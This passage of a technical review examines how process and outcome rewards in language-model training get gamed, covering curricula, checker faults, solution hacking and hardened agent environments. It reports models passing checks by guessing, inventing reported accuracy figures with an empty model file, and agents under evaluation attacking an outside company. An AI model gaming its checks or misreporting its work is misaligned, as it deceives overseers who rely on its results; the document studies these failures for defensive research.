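The papers that introduced ReCode, PROGRS, PRPO and VPPO compare these methods with outcome-only training and with other uses of process scores, but not with annealing schedules. *ConsensusBench* has the closest comparison. Switching from the proxy to the outcome reward gave higher accuracy on MATH-500 than a rule that counted the proxy only for wrong answers. That rule has the opposite effect from outcome gating, so the result does not show whether a schedule would beat gating.

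*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) provides a baseline that gating would have to match. It compared three ways of training a video-editing model: with a process reward at constant weight, with a process reward whose weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30, and with the outcome reward alone. At constant weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The model overused the rewarded behaviour, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut short, compared with 0.3% after training on the outcome reward alone.

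Reducing the weight fixed much of this. On three kinds of editing task, the schedule averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. On a fourth, called Fine Cut, the schedule improved on the untrained model by 0.141 and outcome-only training by 0.050. But the researchers chose the schedule after seeing how training at constant weight had gone wrong. A gated reward would not have needed a failed run to set its timing, though it might have provided less help early on.

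### Lengthening the problems instead

A designer can also avoid proxies by starting with problems short enough for the policy to solve. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school mathematics questions from GSM8K so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. For example, a babysitter's earnings might determine the price of a wallet in the second question. Training begins with single questions and adds one question at a time, up to chains of five. The policy earns a reward only for the last answer in the chain.

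The researchers prove that, in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length if training starts on the longest chains, but only in proportion to length with a curriculum. In the ten-step proof, only one full attempt in 1,024 succeeds at first. If the designer instead adds a new step only once each earlier step is about 93% reliable, the first nine steps succeed together about 54% of the time when the tenth is added. Even if the new step succeeds only half the time, more than a quarter of full attempts then succeed.

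In the same model, a policy rewarded for every correct step also achieves this improvement. A curriculum can therefore provide the main benefit of dense rewards without a proxy for progress. The proof assumes that each chain length requires a separate skill, stored in its own parameters, and that the policy does not forget earlier skills. It also assumes that the policy masters each length before moving on, and that the learning signal does not shrink too quickly as the policy masters that length.

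The experiment did not meet the mastery condition. Each stage lasted a fixed 200 steps, and after the second stage the model solved 85.9% of single questions but only 56.2% of two-question chains. The curriculum still worked. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by chain length, with all trained versions using equal compute.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
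| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of four and five questions. Training on mixed lengths left the model much less accurate than before training at every chain length, which suggests that something else went wrong in that run and makes it a weak baseline. Even after the curriculum, the model solved only 9.8% of five-question chains. If errors on the five questions were independent, its accuracy on single questions would imply about 47%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains also require skills such as keeping track of earlier results.

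Some of the improvement carried over to other tests. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2% on MATH-500 and from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024. Training on ordinary GSM8K questions instead gave 66.2% and 6.9%. On chains of six to eight questions, which were longer than any in training, the curriculum model outperformed the original model when both had 128 attempts. This suggests that training did more than increase how often the model produced solutions it could already find.

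The method needs tasks that a designer can shorten without losing the skill that matters, and that have a reliable answer to check at every length. Chained school questions meet these conditions, but a theorem that depends on one difficult lemma may have no easier version that teaches the policy to prove it. A curriculum also needs a rule for when to lengthen the problems. If the designer lengthens them too soon, correct answers become rare and learning slows, but the policy never earns a reward for merely appearing to make progress.

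## Where the final-answer reward is itself gamed

Annealing schedules and curricula both end with the outcome reward alone, so their value depends on how well the check on the final answer measures what the designer wants. That check is also a proxy, and a policy can pass it with a wrong answer or with a right answer reached by a method the designer would reject.

### The objective, the criterion and the check

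Suppose a designer wants a model to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The true objective is code that other programmers can rely on. The stated criterion is that the function returns the median of any non-empty list. The actual check is three tests, each on a list with an odd number of entries. A function that sorts the list and returns the middle entry passes all three and earns the same reward of 1 as a correct function, even though it is wrong for most lists of even length.

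More tests can narrow the gap between the check and the criterion if the tests are correct. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote for faulty test suites rejected the reference solution. The checker may have other faults too. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that some checkers accept printed output as evidence that a program works, and proposes searching for such faults before training starts.

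No number of tests closes the gap between what the reward checks and the true objective. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that look up the original fix for a bug instead of working out their own. The copied code may be entirely correct, but rewarding it reinforces searching for leaked answers.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors in the check do less harm than their frequency suggests. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random, a correct answer still receives 0.7 more reward than a wrong one on average, so training is slower but moves in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) and concluded that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards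 flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that the policy can trigger are much more dangerous. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also covered in the review, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

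Incomplete tests may fall between these cases. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP dataset. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and others used a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. However, on new tasks scored with the larger test set, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74.

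Zhang confirmed real bugs in about 48% of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The untrained model already wrote such programs, and they did not become more common during training. Writing a buggy program that passes the tests for one task usually doesn't help with the next one, so the policy probably had no general trick to learn. The experiment covers small models and 400 training steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

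### Right answers from the wrong method

In mathematics and science, a model can often find an answer by searching or guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls this solution hacking when the shortcut replaces the step the problem is meant to test. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that number until a sequence matched. The answer was correct, but the model had skipped the number theory the problem was designed to require.

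An unusual method does not count as a hack if it establishes the answer. Trying candidate answers is legitimate when the problem calls for it and the model rules out the alternatives. To apply this distinction, experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions without knowing how an earlier automatic check had classified them. The researchers used these labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three language models, which voted on each solution. No model voted on its own work.

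The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms, though false alarms would matter more on problem sets where shortcuts are rare. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among answers marked correct, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much weaker GPT-4.1.

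The researchers also told three models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Shortcuts therefore accounted for about 60% of the lost accuracy, and lost sound solutions accounted for the rest.

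Training on final answers could encourage this behaviour. A guess that is right 10% of the time earns an average reward of 0.1, while admitting failure earns nothing. But Ren and colleagues call this link a conjecture and explicitly do not claim causality. They tested finished models and did not train any with different rewards. Their comparison of successive versions also gave mixed results, with shortcuts becoming less common in newer GPT and Gemini models but more common in Claude Opus 4.8 than in its predecessor.

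Scoring each step would not necessarily solve the problem, because a numerical search may contain no incorrect step and a genuine derivation may contain small slips. When the researchers used a step checker to look for shortcuts, it passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones.

### Shortcuts in tasks with tools

An agent that can read and edit files has more ways to pass a check. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on four kinds of six-step tasks: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing records from several files. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the results, and a separate program searched the activity logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

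In one task, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. The visible checker only confirmed that the report contained the right kinds of numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty model file. The hidden grader caught this, but using the visible checker as the reward would have reinforced the cheating.

Thaman compared R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of work. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models' later training differed in other ways. The statistical intervals may also be too narrow because they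 treat steps within the same task as independent observations.

Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting file access, protecting the files used for grading, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across all models, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Access control can therefore block shortcuts without making legitimate solutions much harder. The results do not show what a policy would learn from long training in the hardened environment.

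Every model used exploits more often on harder tasks, even though the available exploits stayed the same. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. Honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the easier ones, so the shortcuts saved more work.

The effects of gaming the reward can reach beyond the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

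### Too little process reward, or too much

Removing the process reward leaves a successful shortcut unpunished, but keeping it gives the policy a proxy to exploit. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a process score between 0 and 1 adds up to *w*. The policy can work in three ways:

- Honest work succeeds with probability *p* and has an average process score of 0.6.
- A shortcut finds the right answer half the time and has a process score of 0.
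- A fluent but empty solution is never correct and has a process score of 1.

Honest work earns *p* + 0.6*w* on average, the shortcut earns 0.5, and the empty solution earns *w*. The table shows the range of weights in which honest work earns the most.

| Success rate of honest work | Weight needed to beat the shortcut | Weight above which the empty solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
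| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 1.00 |

If honest work succeeds 20% of the time or less, no weight on the process reward makes it the best choice. If it succeeds 40% of the time, any weight between 0.17 and 1 does, but a schedule that lowers the weight to zero gives the shortcut the highest reward again. Improving the final check helps more directly. If better tests reduced the shortcut's success rate to 15%, honest work that succeeded 20% of the time would earn a higher reward than the shortcut, even without a process reward.

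In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed both sides of this problem in one experiment. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program used ten features, such as the user's role, and the researchers could calculate exactly which ones had determined each decision. Their true score is high only if an explanation cites the features that mattered and leaves out the rest. The table gives this score on access-control programs not seen in training. Entries with two numbers show the results of two runs.

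| Training reward | True score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 0.731 |
| The true score itself | 0.838, 0.905 |
| True score, with features identified by a language model | 0.865 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Share of the deciding features cited | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |

The model learned almost nothing about reasons from the outcome reward. It already stated the right decision nearly every time, so 137 of the 150 updates had no learning signal. The last reward in the table, for sufficiency, made the explanations worse, because adding features to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient. In one case, the model cited eight features when only three mattered, which gets the full sufficiency reward but a true score of only about 0.55.

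Training on sufficiency ended about 0.22 below training on the true score in the original runs, but only 0.02 to 0.10 below it in ten further comparisons on different software. The task is also unusually favourable to process rewards, because its designer can calculate the real reasons for an answer, which is rarely possible.

### Keeping a small process term

A small process term can favour sound reasoning among correct answers while correctness still dominates the reward. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives full process credit to correct answers and a quarter of it to incorrect ones, so the policy can still learn from a group in which every answer is wrong. The weights ensure that any correct answer in a valid format earns more than any incorrect answer.

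As with outcome gating, a policy could still raise its average reward by giving up some correct answers for higher process scores. The ranking also places a lucky guess above an honest attempt that fails. If shortcuts succeed much more often than honest work, a small process term will not change which one gets more reward on average.

### An audit outside the reward

A designer can also inspect the reasoning without rewarding it, for example by having experts review a random sample of attempts every few hundred updates. If shortcuts become more common, the designer can stop the run, repair the tests or return to an earlier version of the policy. Because the reviewers' verdicts never enter the reward, training does not directly push the policy to fool them. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the checker's errors on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

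A designer can audit the reward before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score. The outcome reward did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the sufficiency reward 21% of the time. This test can only reveal faults that the designer thought to include in the examples.

The argument for training on the audit is that detecting shortcuts does not by itself teach the policy to reason better. If 30% of correct answers come from shortcuts, an outcome reward will keep reinforcing those shortcuts, however carefully someone counts them. Arunkumar and colleagues' results with the language model, from a single run, also show that an imperfect judge can sometimes work well as a reward.

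But training on the audit rewards the policy for any text that passes the audit. Ren and colleagues found that their first automatic auditor tended to accept text that merely looked like a derivation. In one solution, a model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A policy trained on that auditor's verdicts could learn to make more such claims.

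Retraining the auditor on known tricks helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which such retraining reduced a judge's wrongful approvals during training from an average of 655 to 42. A new search still found short pieces of text that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases. A designer who trains on process judgements therefore needs a second audit that is kept out of the reward. Repeatedly using that audit to choose between runs still puts some optimization pressure on it, though much less than using it in every update would.

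A more speculative position is that no fixed check can withstand ever stronger optimisation, so the checking system has to improve along with the policy. The verifier would keep a record of past exploits and write new tests against them, and a more expensive reviewer would audit random attempts. The policy could also flag a task as impossible or a test as wrong, and would earn reward for accurately predicting whether the reviewer would agree. This would give it an alternative to cheating on tasks it cannot solve honestly. However, the reviewer's judgements would also affect training, so the policy could learn to exploit the reviewer's mistakes too.
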